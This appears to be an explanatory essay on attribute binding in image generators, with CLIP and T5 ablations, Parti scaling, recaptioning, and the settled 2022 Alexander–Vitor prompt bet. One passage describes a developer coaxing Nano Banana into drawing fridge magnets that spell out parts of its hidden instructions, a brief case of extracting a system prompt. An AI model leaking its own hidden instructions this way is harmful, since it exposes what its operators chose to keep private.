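A more systematic test by Trusca and colleagues suggests that Stable Diffusion came close to treating such pairs alike. They took 100 pairs of objects and attributes, wrote a prompt for each, and swapped the attributes to make 100 more. They trained a separate network to judge which of the two prompts a picture had come from. The network was right for 91% of real photographs but only 59.1% of Stable Diffusion's pictures, where guessing would give 50%. For DeepFloyd IF's pictures, it was right 69.3% of the time.

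Weak binding and prior override are therefore probably not independent. A generator with a clear record of which object is green can use it to overcome that object's usual colour. If it has only a loose collection of "green", "red", "stop sign" and "flowers", its best remaining guide is the usual colours, which would make the sign red. This fits Kirk and Krueger's guess that both problems played a part. It also means that a better CLIP could have helped with the stop sign even if the red originally came from the training pictures.

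### How far a small change to CLIP helped

Yuksekgonul and colleagues tried almost exactly what the commenter had suggested. For each caption in a collection of photographs, they made a false caption by swapping nouns, adjectives, verb phrases or other parts. They also added pictures that closely resembled the original. They fine-tuned an existing version of CLIP because training one from scratch would have cost too much.

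| Test | Guessing | CLIP | CLIP after hard-negative training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which object has which attribute | 50% | 62% | 71% |
| Which object does what to which | 50% | 63% | 81% |
| Word order in COCO captions | 20% | 46% | 86% |
| Word order in Flickr30k captions | 20% | 59% | 91% |

The new version was about as good as the old one at ordinary recognition tasks. Of the abilities that did improve, the smallest gain was in binding, the one most relevant to the stop sign. The change removed about a quarter of CLIP's binding errors, compared with about three quarters of its errors on the word-order tests. In those tests, a model must reject captions with exchanged or shuffled words, which is very close to what CLIP was trained to do during fine-tuning.

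Even these gains may be overstated. *SugarCrepe* (Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) found that all the existing tests of this kind let models succeed without understanding the pictures. Models that could not see the pictures did better than the leading models that could. A false caption such as "the grass is eating the horse" is easy to reject because it is nonsense, so a model can score well by favouring plausible sentences. Hsieh and colleagues used language models to write false captions that sounded natural, then filtered their test to reduce the remaining clues. When they retested methods meant to teach composition, they found that earlier results had "hugely overestimated" the improvement.

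An image generator whose text encoder had learned only this shortcut of favouring plausible descriptions would be no better at drawing a green stop sign, and might be worse, because stop signs are usually red. To avoid this, developers would need to train the encoder with hard negatives that are as believable as the true captions, and to include true captions of unusual scenes.

Adjusting CLIP for use in a generator also helped but did not solve the problem. When Zarei and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP's entire text encoder inside Stable Diffusion, the colour score rose from 0.38 to 0.52, slightly less than with their second linear correction. None of these experiments rebuilt DALL-E 2 around a CLIP trained with hard negatives, which would have been the most direct test of the commenter's claim.

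The commenter was right that CLIP's training gave it little reason to learn binding and that hard negatives would help. They were wrong about how DALL-E 2 used CLIP, but this barely weakens their argument, since CLIP's weakness could still affect the picture in another way. Their prediction that the failure would disappear immediately was much too optimistic, because hard negatives removed only part of CLIP's weakness and the drawing network would still have made mistakes even with a perfect text encoder.

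However, their broader conclusion about future systems didn't depend on this repair. It required only that some known method could do better, and Google had announced Imagen a month before the commenter wrote. When Clark and Jaini later tested Imagen by having it choose between two captions, it chose the right pairing of shapes and colours essentially every time. That task is much easier than drawing a scene, and Imagen had still drawn a red cone on a blue cube when the prompt called for a grey one. But the test result makes it hard to argue that the techniques of 2022 could not represent which object had which colour.

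## What reduced the failures, larger models or different methods

Imagen's text encoder was both larger than CLIP's and trained on a different task. Most later improvements in image generators are ambiguous in the same way, because companies tend to enlarge and redesign a system in the same release. This makes it hard to say whether size fixed the colours, as Alexander expected, or a new training method did, as the commenter expected. The best evidence comes from ablations, in which developers change only one part of a system and measure the difference. Scores from before 2025 come from generators that have since been replaced, so they are used here only to judge the effect of each change.

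### Imagen's encoder

Imagen took its encoder from T5, a language model that Google had trained on text alone. In training, T5 had to restore pieces removed from a text. To fill the gap in "the fire engine was red and the taxi was ___", it helps to keep track of which colour goes with which vehicle, something CLIP's training almost never rewards. Imagen paired the largest T5 encoder, T5-XXL (4.6 billion parameters), with an image network of 2 billion parameters (Saharia, Chan and colleagues, 2022, *Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding*).

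Saharia and colleagues tested the effect of size by training a small version of Imagen with each of five sizes of the T5 text encoder. Larger encoders improved both the quality of the pictures and how well they matched their captions. Enlarging the image network from 300 million to 2 billion parameters also helped, but the researchers concluded that the encoder's size mattered more.

This conclusion is less secure for colours than it sounds. The largest T5 encoder was more than 50 times the size of the smallest, while the largest image network was only about seven times the size of the smallest, so changing the encoder had more chance to make a difference. Saharia and colleagues also measured how well pictures fitted their captions with CLIP, which barely detects which object has which colour. T5-XXL did no better than CLIP's own text encoder on that measure when the captions described everyday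 photographs.

T5 did better than CLIP's encoder when the prompts were harder and people judged the pictures. Saharia and colleagues trained two image networks of 1 billion parameters each, one with T5-XXL and one with CLIP's encoder. They tested both on DrawBench, the 200 prompts on which they also compared Imagen with DALL-E 2. One of its 11 categories covers colours, with prompts such as "A black apple and a green backpack". Twenty-five people per category compared the pictures, and in all 11 categories the raters thought that the pictures made with T5 matched the prompts better.

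The experiment with five sizes of T5 isolates the effect of encoder size, but its score can't detect swapped colours. The comparison with CLIP covers colours, but it changes the encoder's size and training together. That comparison also needed fairly large image networks, because networks with 300 million parameters had done much worse on DrawBench. This fits the later result for DeepFloyd IF, whose colour score was much lower with a smaller image network.

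In another ablation, which changed only the method, Saharia and colleagues compared an image network that received one summary of the prompt with one that could use the numbers for each word. The first network's pictures were noticeably worse, both in quality and in how well they matched the text. This is consistent with the previous section's suggestion that CLIP's summary loses the link between colours and shapes, while its numbers for separate words keep much of it.

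### Parti from 350 million to 20 billion parameters

The closest thing to a pure test of size came from another Google generator, Parti. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Autoregressive Models for Content-Rich Text-to-Image Generation*, described it in June 2022, the month of the stop-sign post. Parti isn't a diffusion model. It divides a picture into a grid of 32 by 32 squares and represents each square by one of 8,192 visual tokens, which work rather like words. The network then predicts the 1,024 tokens one after another, as a language model predicts text:

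P(x₁, …, x₁₀₂₄ | prompt) = Πᵢ P(xᵢ | prompt, x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

Yu and colleagues trained four sizes of Parti on the same mixture of data. They measured quality with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the overall statistics of generated pictures with those of real photographs. A lower FID is better.

| Parameters | FID |
|---|---|
| 350 million | 14.10 |
| 750 million | 10.71 |
| 3 billion | 8.10 |
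| 20 billion | 7.23 |

The last step multiplied the size by almost seven but improved the score by less than one point. There was still room for improvement, since a random selection of real photographs scored 2.47. However, FID measures realism and variety, not whether images match the prompt, so a generator could get an excellent score while giving every chair the wrong colour.

Yu and colleagues therefore had people compare the two largest versions on about 1,600 prompts. Five people judged each pair of pictures, and most of them thought the larger model's picture matched the prompt better in 62.7% of cases. To get a rough sense of what this means, suppose that the larger model draws a correct picture with probability p and the smaller with probability q. If raters choose the correct picture when only one is correct and otherwise guess, the larger model wins a fraction

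½ + (p − q)/2

of the comparisons. A win rate of 62.7% then corresponds to a difference of about 25 percentage points in success. The true difference may be smaller, because raters can also prefer the less wrong of two wrong pictures. The gain was also uneven. It was especially large for written words, unusual perspectives and imaginary scenes, while the smaller model was sometimes just as good at prompts that tested fine details.

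Parti still made the familiar mistakes with 20 billion parameters. When Yu and colleagues asked for two baseballs beside three tennis balls, some baseballs came out yellow. A statue's crown took the colour of its shirt. The model also miscoloured the shapes when prompted for red cubes, a blue sphere and green cones. Of the prompts for a horse on an astronaut, only one that avoided the word "riding" worked, and only sometimes.

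These examples don't show how often Parti failed. Yu and colleagues deliberately chose many of them from pictures that their system had ranked low, and better pictures often existed for the same prompts. They also didn't count colour errors at each model size, so we can't use the trend to estimate whether the errors would disappear at 200 billion parameters. Making the network 57 times larger improved Parti's pictures considerably, but every major type of binding error remained.

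Yu and colleagues compared Parti with WordsEye, a 2001 program that used rules to parse a prompt's grammar and then arranged three-dimensional models to match. WordsEye could draw only a narrow range of scenes, but it precisely handled counting, negation and position, which Parti often got wrong. Yu and colleagues suggested that researchers revisit such ideas, but later generators mostly took a different approach.

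### Better captions for the same pictures

An image generator can learn what colour words mean only from captions that use them. According to *Paper Summary #12* (2024), a blogger's account of OpenAI's paper on DALL-E 3, captions from the web tend to leave out background details and the colours, sizes, positions and number of objects. If few captions mention colour, the network has few examples that connect "green" with a particular part of a picture.

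To address these failures in DALL-E 3, released in 2023, OpenAI trained a separate network to describe pictures in detail and used it to relabel the training data. The new captions supplied information that was in the pictures but missing from the original captions.

According to the technology news site The Decoder, OpenAI first trained three image generators, one on captions written by people, one on short machine-written captions and one on detailed machine-written captions. This is the right way to isolate the effect of captions, but the published gain looks tiny. A generator trained on 95% machine-written captions scored 27.1 on CLIP's measure of how well a picture fits its prompt, compared with 26.8 for one trained on captions written by people. Since swapped colours barely affect that measure, the machine-written captions could have improved colour binding much more than they improved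 the score.

Comparisons between the finished products show a bigger difference. The tutorial site Learn Prompting scores DALL-E 3 at 81.0% for following prompts and DALL-E 2 at 52.4%. The site labels these figures vaguely, so they are only a rough guide, and they can't show how much the captions contributed. OpenAI has not published DALL-E 3's size or a full account of how it differs from DALL-E 2.

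*Precision or Recall?* (2024) notes that other developers adopted the technique, training the image generators Stable Diffusion 3 and PixArt-α on captions written by models that process both pictures and language. These captioning models are themselves large networks, so better captions are partly an indirect benefit of scale. Captioning models can also pass on their mistakes. If one describes a yellow chair beside blue curtains as a blue chair beside yellow curtains, the generator will learn the swap.

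### Text and picture in one network

In the original Stable Diffusion, the text encoder converts the prompt into numbers before the drawing starts, and those numbers then stay fixed. Stable Diffusion 3, from 2024, uses a joint transformer, a type of network in which each word and each patch of the unfinished picture can use information from all the others. The network can therefore revise the numbers for "green" based on what the picture already contains.

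Stable Diffusion 3 also changed its text encoders. *oboro* (2025), a paper on another generator in this family, credits a "significant breakthrough" to the combination of CLIP with T5 in Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1. The earlier Stable Diffusion XL used two CLIP encoders, which improved nuance but not structural understanding. This is a judgement by other developers rather than an ablation, but it agrees with Google's raters and suggests that adding more of the same kind of encoder did little for binding.

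Results from Zarei and colleagues support this. Their linear correction to the text encoder's output raised the colour score of the original Stable Diffusion by 16 points out of 100, and that of the newer and larger Stable Diffusion XL by 20. The larger model was therefore using its text encoder no better, at least for colours. PixArt-α, which has a T5 encoder and was trained on detailed captions, still gained 14 points, so these popular remedies also left many errors that a simple correction could fix.

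Zarei and colleagues also found that they could switch off the correction after roughly the first fifth of the drawing process and keep most of the benefit. A diffusion model apparently sets a picture's composition very early, while the picture is still mostly noise. If the sign starts to turn red then, the remaining steps will mostly add detail to a red sign. So it may help to decide what goes where before drawing, or to inspect the finished picture and try again.

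### Generators inside language models, with plans and checks

In March 2025 OpenAI built image generation into GPT-4o, the language model behind ChatGPT. On his weblog, Willison (2026) quotes the developer Max Woolf's explanation that OpenAI's model, gpt-image-1, produces a picture token by token, much as ChatGPT produces text. Google's Nano Banana works the same way, using 1,290 tokens per picture. Woolf found that Nano Banana followed prompts far better than its competitors, for example when asked to make five separate edits to a picture of a skull-shaped pancake.

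Parti had also drawn pictures token by token in 2022, so that method alone can't explain the improvement. The new elements were presumably the much more capable language model and its training data, but the developers disclose too little for outsiders to check. The announcements that Willison records give prices, speeds and claims about following instructions, but no parameter counts or ablations. When OpenAI released two versions of ChatGPT Images 2.5 in September 2026, Willison had to infer from its advice to customers which one was stronger. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, compared the step from gpt-image-1 to gpt-image-2 to the step from GPT-3 to GPT-5, but that comparison doesn't identify what changed.

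Some clues suggest that these systems plan before they draw. Woolf got Nano Banana to draw a refrigerator covered in magnets that appeared to spell out parts of its hidden instructions. The words are often misspelled, but they seem to include an instruction to rewrite the user's request as a detailed caption covering the subject, background, composition and colours. If the text is genuine, a language model turns each short prompt into the kind of description that recent generators have trained on. It could expand "a green stop sign in a field of red flowers" into several sentences that make clear which thing is green.

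Sometimes a separate language model plans the work. In July 2026 Willison asked GPT-5.6 Sol for an animated pelican on a bicycle. The model called gpt-image-2 several times, first to draw a reference picture of the character and then to draw the frames of each movement from it, so no single image had to meet every requirement of the task.

Checking is easier to analyse. A generator that drew the stop sign green only 20% of the time would produce at least one green sign in 16 independent attempts 97% of the time. The difficulty is picking it out. Suppose that each picture is correct with probability p, that a checker accepts a correct picture with probability a and a wrong one with probability b, and that the program keeps trying until the checker accepts. The share of accepted pictures that are correct is then

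p·a / [p·a + (1 − p)·b]

With p = 0.2, a = 0.9 and b = 0.1, the probability is 69%. If the checker can't tell the colours apart, a equals b and the probability stays at 20%, however many pictures the program draws.

Parti already worked somewhat like this. It drew 16 pictures for each prompt, and a second network ranked them by how well they fitted the text. The ranking seemed to help with counting, and for "five red apples" the six top-ranked pictures all had exactly five. But it made negation worse. When the prompt called for a plate with no bananas, the network ranked some of the few correct pictures very low. A checker helps only with mistakes it can recognise, so language models that can examine pictures closely could make checking much more useful than it was in 2022. None of the developers' announcements that Willison describes measures how much checking contributes.

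Whatever the cause, the old astronaut problem is now much less of an obstacle. In April 2026 a user asked ChatGPT Images 2.0 for a horse riding an astronaut who was riding a pelican that was riding a bicycle. The picture showed all three relations correctly, although hardly any training pictures can have shown that arrangement. It is a single picture that someone thought worth sharing, so it is weak evidence of reliability.

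### Why seeing every combination is impossible

A sceptic could still suspect that generators improved by memorising more combinations, with each larger collection of pictures adding a few more green benches and blue bananas. Counting shows that this can't be the whole explanation. With 100 kinds of object and 10 colours, there are 1,000 ways to colour a single object. But there are 4,950 ways to choose two different objects, and each pair can have 10 · 10 combinations of colours, which makes 495,000 scenes. For m different objects, the number is

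C(100, m) · 10ᵐ

where C(100, m) is the number of ways to choose m objects out of 100.

| Objects in the scene | Different scenes |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 495,000 |
| 3 | about 162 million |
| 4 | about 39 billion |

LAION-400M, which Google used in training both Imagen and Parti, has about 400 million captioned pictures. Even if each showed a different scene of four coloured objects from this small list, they would cover only about 1% of the possible scenes. That total leaves out sizes, textures, positions and the thousands of other things people ask for.

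Real image collections cover combinations of adjectives and nouns very unevenly. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, checked which adjectives and nouns occur together in LAION-400M and found that most of the possible pairs were missing. Even plausible pairs such as "tiny seat" and "melted apple" occur rarely or never. Collecting more pictures from the same sources would mainly add examples of pairs that are already common, such as red apples.

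In 445,500 of the 495,000 two-object scenes, the objects have different colours, and swapping those colours produces another scene on the list. A generator that reliably draws both versions for objects that rarely appeared together in its training data must be doing something more general than reproducing examples from it. Researchers can test this directly in small artificial worlds, where they know exactly what a network was trained on.

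### Learning to draw a blue triangle

Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, made images of circles and triangles that were red or blue and large or small, giving eight combinations. They trained a diffusion model on a large red circle and the three shapes that each differed from it in one property, and held out the other four combinations. The model received three digits for shape, size and colour instead of a sentence, so a text encoder that muddled the request couldn't cause any errors.

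The model learned to draw all four unseen combinations, some later than others. After four passes through the data it had roughly learned shapes and sizes. Until about the tenth pass it tended to draw things red, the most common colour in training, even when the digits specified blue. By about the twentieth it could draw the unseen blue combinations that differed from a training example in one property. The small blue triangle differed from every training example in at least two properties, and the model drew it correctly only after about 40 passes.

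After ten passes through the training pictures, this model made errors much like the red stop sign. An association learned from the training data overrode the request, and the model failed on combinations it had never seen. Thirty more passes through the same pictures fixed the problem, with no change to the network. Failure on new combinations early in training is therefore poor evidence that a method can never succeed.

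The last ability appeared suddenly because it requires every property to be right at once. If the model gets each of n independent properties right with probability r, it draws the whole object correctly with probability rⁿ. With three properties, increasing r from 50% to 95% raises the success rate from 12.5% to 86%. For a scene with six properties, increasing r from 80% to 95% raises it from 26% to 74%. Steady progress on simple abilities can therefore look like a breakthrough on complicated prompts. A generator that is nearly perfect at each part of a scene will also still fail often on long prompts, even if it has no special defect in composition.

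Okawa and colleagues also varied how often an important example appeared in the training data. The model quickly learned to change colours once the data included about ten large blue circles, but it needed more large red triangles to learn to change shapes. A model may therefore not need many pictures of green stop signs, the rare counterexample discussed earlier, if it has learned from other objects how to change a colour. But below some minimum number of examples, it may not learn the general ability at all.

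The model could also fail because of the examples it was trained on. In another experiment, the only small objects in training were blue triangles, while the large ones were red circles, red triangles and blue circles. When Okawa and colleagues asked for small circles, the model drew small triangles, because nothing in its training had separated being small from being a triangle. They then fine-tuned it on extra examples. Adding large blue triangles did not help, which is unsurprising since these don't show a small circle either. Adding small circles taught the model to draw them but made it forget other things it had learned.

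This is a small working example of what worried Kirk and Krueger. It also shows where the worry applies, because the same kind of network, trained in the same way, had no lasting difficulty when the original four combinations let each property vary separately.

How far this carries over to large generators is uncertain. Okawa and colleagues compare their toy model to the mice that biologists study before drawing conclusions about people. They found a similar order of learning, with some exceptions, with photographs of faces that varied in gender, hair colour and smiling. They also noticed a likely example of the same problem in Stable Diffusion. It could draw lizards in new colours, but when asked for a panda in an unusual colour, it tended to change the background or lighting instead. Its training data had probably shown lizards in many colours but pandas only in black and white.

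### More pictures or more varied pictures

Uselis and colleagues separated the effect of the quantity of data from that of its variety. Their networks identified two properties of a single object in a picture, such as its shape and colour, rather than generating images. If each property has n possible values, there are n² combinations, and the training data included only k combinations for each value. With ten shapes, ten colours and k = 2, a network would be trained on 20 combinations and tested on the other 80.

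Adding more pictures of the same combinations did not improve performance on the unseen ones. Adding more values and more combinations did. When variety was low, the networks relied on misleading patterns. With more variety they learned useful features, and with a great deal of it they represented an object as a sum of its properties:

v(green stop sign) = v(green) + v(stop sign)

Uselis and colleagues proved that if a network represents objects in this way, two combinations for each value are enough for it to recognise all the rest. The reason is that known combinations can supply the missing one. A network that has seen red stop signs, red doors and green doors can work out that

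v(green stop sign) = v(red stop sign) + v(green door) − v(red door)

and needs no picture of a green stop sign. With 100 objects and 10 colours, two well-chosen colours for each object would require only 200 of the 1,000 pairings.

Large existing networks had only part of this structure. Uselis and colleagues tested several, including CLIP, under the most favourable conditions they could create, even choosing the version of each network that scored best on the test itself. The networks did better than chance on unseen combinations but were far from perfect. Training on enormous amounts of ordinary web data had therefore given them only a partial ability to recombine properties.

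These experiments are more relevant to prior override than to swapped colours, because each picture contained only one object. If a network represented a scene with two objects as a single sum, that sum would be the bag of words described earlier. A generator needs to recombine properties within each object and keep one object's properties separate from another's. Neither Okawa and colleagues nor Uselis and colleagues tested whether varied data teaches a network to do both.

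Variety in the data made the networks generalise. For properties visible in the picture, this is evidence against Kirk and Krueger's argument that even more varied data would not remove causal confusion. But the results also contradict the simplest optimistic view of scaling, that a developer only has to collect more pictures of the same kind.

### Which optimists the record favours

Alexander had predicted that DALL-E 3 would be much bigger than DALL-E 2 but otherwise basically the same. Nobody outside OpenAI can check whether it was much bigger, but it was not otherwise the same, because OpenAI had rewritten most of the training captions. Parti was a better test of the effect of size, and its larger versions did better but still made colour errors. Alexander's vaguer forecasts were more accurate. He had guessed, for example, that a slightly better language model would solve most of DALL-E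 2's problems, and replacing CLIP's encoder with T5 was one of the clearest improvements.

The commenter was right that a change in training could reduce errors that more of the same training could not, but the improvement took several changes over several years rather than one small repair to CLIP. For most of these changes, no published experiment shows how much they helped with colours specifically.

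The evidence better supports the commenter's claim about the ceiling of present techniques. The red stop signs of June 2022 were a poor guide to what known methods could achieve. By the end of that month, Google had described generators that used a language model as the text encoder, drew pictures token by token, and had a second network choose among the results. Parti was also trained partly on machine-written captions, more than a year before DALL-E 3 made the technique famous. Developers later used these methods on a larger scale and with much better language models, but they did not have to invent a new kind of intelligence to generate a picture of a horse riding an astronaut.

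This comes closest to Gwern's version of optimism, in which known methods and larger models work together. Their effects are hard to separate further because several of the new methods were only worth using with large models. A small language model writes poor captions and is an unreliable checker. Marcus was right that scaling a fixed design would not be enough. However, the changes that worked best were mostly new ways of training and combining neural networks, and hardly any involved the explicit rules for symbols that he had recommended.

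## The 2022 bet on five prompts and how it was settled

In June 2022, the month of the stop-sign post, Scott Alexander and Vitor bet on what image generators would be able to draw three years later. Unlike most forecasters in this dispute, they agreed in advance on the prompts, the pass mark and a judge. Alexander won, but the pass mark was low enough that a quite unreliable generator could have reached it.

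### The terms and the stake

On 1 June 2025 they would give five prompts to the best image generator that either of them could get access to, with Alexander deciding which was best. The prompts asked for:

- a library scene in stained glass, in which a woman has a raven on her shoulder and the raven has a key in its mouth
- an oil painting of a man in a factory who is looking at a cat in a top hat
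- a digital picture of a child riding a llama through a desert, with a bell on the llama's tail
- a 3D render of an astronaut in space holding a fox that wears lipstick
- pixel art of a farmer in a cathedral holding a red basketball

The generator would draw ten images for each prompt. Alexander would win if, for at least three of the five prompts, at least one image showed the scene correctly in every detail. The loser would pay $100. If the two disagreed about the images, Gwern would decide, although he was an optimist about image generators.

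Surge AI, a company that hires people to rate the output of AI systems, wrote in 2022 that Alexander stood to win $3,000, but gave no source. In a 2025 post, Alexander gave the stake as $100 and asked Vitor for that amount, so the larger figure is probably a mistake.

The red basketball is the closest of the five to a green stop sign, because basketballs are usually orange. The fox prompt tests binding more directly, because a generator that relies only on which things usually appear together will put the lipstick on the astronaut rather than the fox.

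The terms did not limit how the generator worked, so Alexander could have won with a much bigger DALL-E 2 or with the kind of hybrid that Marcus recommended. The outcome could therefore show how soon generators improved, but not what caused the improvement.

### Early rounds

DALL-E 2 failed all five prompts in June 2022. Most of its pictures contained the right things in a more ordinary arrangement than the prompt described, often with the lipstick on the astronaut. One showed a creature that was half fox, half astronaut.

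That September, Alexander claimed victory in *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten. Researchers and testers had helped him run the prompts through newer generators. He gave Google's Imagen three out of five, for the cat, the llama and the basketball. Parti got two, and drew a correct picture for a third prompt on its 11th attempt, one over the limit of ten. Stable Diffusion got none.

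Imagen was not allowed to draw people, so Alexander had replaced them with robots. He later wrote that he and Vitor had agreed to this. In a 2025 comment on Astral Codex Ten, Vitor denied it and complained that Alexander had announced his win without asking whether Vitor accepted the pictures.

Many readers didn't accept Alexander's judgments. Edwin Chen of Surge AI then had ten of the company's raters judge Imagen's pictures. Nine approved one of the cat pictures, but they split five to five on the best llama, because the object Alexander had taken for a bell looked to some like a globe. None thought any of the robots looked like a farmer, and most of the basketballs looked more orange than red. Surge AI concluded that only the cat prompt had clearly passed.

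It also asked people to guess the prompts from the pictures alone. In the guesses it published, nobody mentioned a bell on a tail, a farmer or a fox wearing lipstick. This is a useful check because people who know the prompt may see what they expect to see. In a separate comparison, 20 raters slightly preferred DALL-E 2's robot farmers to Imagen's, although Alexander had counted that prompt as a success for Imagen and a failure for DALL-E 2.

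Alexander withdrew his claim. His retraction, which survives on *Edwin Chen*, a page in an archive of his blog, includes an apology to Vitor.

Chen's *DALL·E 3 and Midjourney Fail Astral Codex Ten's Image Generation Bet* reported the next full test, of two newer generators, in January 2024. Five raters judged ten images per prompt from each generator. None of Midjourney's 50 images passed. DALL-E 3 got the cat right in nine of ten images and the farmer in two. It failed the other three prompts every time, and most of its basketballs were still too orange.

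DALL-E 3 came closest on the fox. Chen showed its two best attempts to people who hadn't seen the prompt and asked them to describe the scenes. Each picture had one of the two required details. In one, the fox wore lipstick but floated in front of the astronaut. In the other, the astronaut was holding the fox, but instead of lipstick, one person described a cherry coming out of its mouth and another described its tongue.

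### Forecasters who expected a win in 2023

Many people had expected Alexander to win by then. On 22 December 2022 the forecasting site Metaculus opened the question *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander’s bet on compositionality* (2022), to be settled to Chen's satisfaction. The crowd's forecast was 90%, from 85 forecasters, but the question resolved No. Alexander gives a lower figure, 62%, for prediction markets on the same event. He doesn't name the markets or say when he checked them, so both figures may be right.

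A common way to score a forecast is to square the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 0 for No and 1 for Yes. Lower scores are better. When the outcome is No, a forecast of 90% scores 0.81, one of 62% scores 0.38, and a coin flip scores 0.25. One miss doesn't prove the forecasters were badly calibrated, since things that are 90% likely still fail to happen one time in ten. But it does show that optimists can be wrong about the timing of progress even when they are right about its direction.

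Vitor said in 2025, "I was too bearish on model progress, but not by a lot", and that a two-year bet would have gone the other way. Vitor is probably right about the two-year bet, but it might have been close. If one in 20 of DALL-E 3's fox pictures would have satisfied the raters, ten attempts would have had about a 40% chance of producing at least one that did. Together with the cat and the farmer, that would have been enough for Vitor to lose.

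### Imagen 3 and GPT-4o

In December 2024, pictures from Imagen 3 appeared online, and Alexander scored them three out of five. The bell was finally on the llama's tail, but he rejected the raven picture because it wasn't stained glass and the fox because it had no lipstick. A forum user who ran the prompts that month also accepted the fox and counted four. Either score would have won the bet, but Alexander couldn't reach Chen for a ruling and decided to wait for the deadline.

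On 1 June 2025 a reader ran the prompts through GPT-4o, and Alexander judged all five pictures correct. Each was the program's first attempt. Gwern agreed that Alexander had won.

| Prompt | DALL-E 2, June 2022 | Imagen, Sept 2022 (Alexander) | Imagen, Sept 2022 (Surge AI) | DALL-E 3, Jan 2024 (Surge AI) | Imagen 3, Dec 2024 (Alexander) | GPT-4o, June 2025 (Alexander, Gwern) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
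| Raven with key | No | No | No | No (0 of 10 images) | No | Yes |
| Cat in top hat | No | Yes | Yes | Yes (9 of 10) | Yes | Yes |
| Llama with bell | No | Yes | No (raters tied) | No (0 of 10) | Yes | Yes |
| Fox in lipstick | No | No | No | No (0 of 10) | No | Yes |
| Red basketball | No | Yes | No | Yes (2 of 10) | Yes | Yes |
| **Total** | 0 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 |

The scores depend heavily on who gave them. Alexander's score for the Imagen pictures differed by two points from the one Chen's raters at Surge AI gave the same pictures. That difference is as large as the gap between Imagen 3's score in December and GPT-4o's in June. The Surge AI raters did not judge the final round.

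The basketball prompt, the one most like the green stop sign, produced the least convincing of GPT-4o's passes. Gwern was willing to call the ball red because the whole picture had a yellow tint, and people normally allow for the light when they judge an object's colour. Some readers thought it was an ordinary orange basketball. Others complained that the lines in the stained glass didn't join up as they would in a real window. But even if a judge had rejected both pictures, Alexander would still have had three passes, and he had nine more attempts at each prompt.

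Alexander wrongly wrote that GPT-4o came out in May 2025. OpenAI began offering the model's image generator on 25 March 2025, according to its post *Introducing 4o Image Generation* (2025). Alexander may have been thinking of May 2024, when OpenAI announced GPT-4o and showed examples of its pictures. OpenAI took more than ten months to release that feature, as Willison (2025) pointed out in a post about the launch, also titled *Introducing 4o Image Generation*.

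The correct date makes the result a little less close than one reader thought, who called it almost a tie because all the earlier attempts had failed. OpenAI also claimed that GPT-4o could handle 10 to 20 different objects, while other systems struggled with about five to eight, and that it was better at matching objects with their traits. The announcement included no measurements to support this. If the claim was accurate, GPT-4o could easily handle prompts with about four things each.

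### How good a generator had to be

Suppose that each image is right with probability p, independently of the others. A prompt passes if at least one of its ten images is right, which has probability

P = 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰

Alexander wins if at least three of the five prompts pass:

P(win) = 10·P³(1 − P)² + 5·P⁴(1 − P) + P⁵

| Share of images that are right | Chance that a prompt passes | Chance of winning the bet |
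|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.18 | 0.05 |
| 5% | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| 10% | 0.65 | 0.77 |
| 20% | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| 50% | 0.999 | almost 1 |

A generator that got 10% of its pictures right would therefore probably have won, and one that got about 6.7% right would have had an even chance. Winning shows that a generator can sometimes draw such scenes, but not that a user can rely on it to do so.

A reader made a similar point, noting that Alexander needed only three correct images out of 50, or 6%. But they had to be for three different prompts. DALL-E 3 got 11 of its 50 images right, or 22%, and still lost because nine of the 11 showed the cat. If it had had a 22% success rate on every prompt, it would have won more than 99% of the time. Ten attempts per prompt help much less when a generator has a consistent weakness, such as never putting a bell on a tail, than when it fails at random.

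GPT-4o did much better than the terms required. A generator that was right 10% of the time would get all five prompts right on the first attempt only once in 100,000 tests, and one that was right 55% of the time would do it about once in 20. GPT-4o's success rate on prompts like these was therefore probably above 55%, assuming Alexander and Gwern judged the pictures fairly, but five pictures are too few to show whether it was 70% or 99%. In hindsight, Alexander thought the judges had been right to reject the earlier models, which had got some pictures right by coincidence.

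### Whether GPT-4o had mastered composition

Alexander published his victory post on 8 July 2025, and Marcus replied the next day. Marcus wrote that he had stayed out of the bet because he thought it was stupid. He mainly objected to the post's opening sentence, in which Alexander said he had bet that AI would "master image compositionality". Marcus called this a motte and bailey, an argument in which someone proves a modest claim and then takes credit for a much bolder one.

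He was right about the wording, because the terms required three prompts out of five, and a generator could have met them while failing most of the time. Alexander had been more careful in his premature 2022 announcement, where he said he didn't want to claim that Imagen had fully mastered the skill.

Marcus also repeated his warning that developers can train on public prompts. A commenter on Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten, suggested guarding against this in future bets by writing ten prompts of equal difficulty, publishing five chosen at random and having the judge keep the other five secret until the deadline. Someone who appears to be Alexander replied that the models did about as well on other prompts of the same difficulty, but gave no figures.

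Marcus himself provided better evidence when he asked GPT-4o for a scientist in a nightclub holding a blue frisbee with a red basketball on top, and it got the picture right. The prompt was new, it put two coloured objects in an unusual arrangement, and Marcus had good reason to want it to fail. One of Alexander's readers altered two of Marcus's well-known prompts from 2022, and ChatGPT correctly drew both a stack of coloured blocks and a horse riding a cowboy, though the reader wasn't certain which model had drawn them. These successes are hard to explain as memorised answers to the bet.

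Not every leading generator was this good. In June, Marcus had reported in *Image generation* that Imagen 4, Google's newest, failed in all four attempts to draw a horse riding an astronaut and still got a stack of coloured blocks wrong. Alexander's terms let him pick the best generator available, so the result doesn't show how widespread the ability was.

GPT-4o failed on the five-character stage prompt described earlier in all four of Marcus's attempts. In the first, the person who should have had one arm had two, the bear that should have had three heads had two, and the bicycle that should have had no wheels had one. The program also misdescribed its mistakes when he asked about them. Marcus said he had found half a dozen clear failures in less than an hour. He predicted that such failures would still be easy to find at the end of 2027, because of limitations inherent in large language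 models, and invited Alexander to bet on it.

His prediction has the opposite weakness to the original bet. As calculated earlier, a critic who tries enough prompts will find failures even in a very good generator, though that generator would almost certainly meet the terms of Alexander's bet. A bet on the failure rate would better test his disagreement with Alexander.

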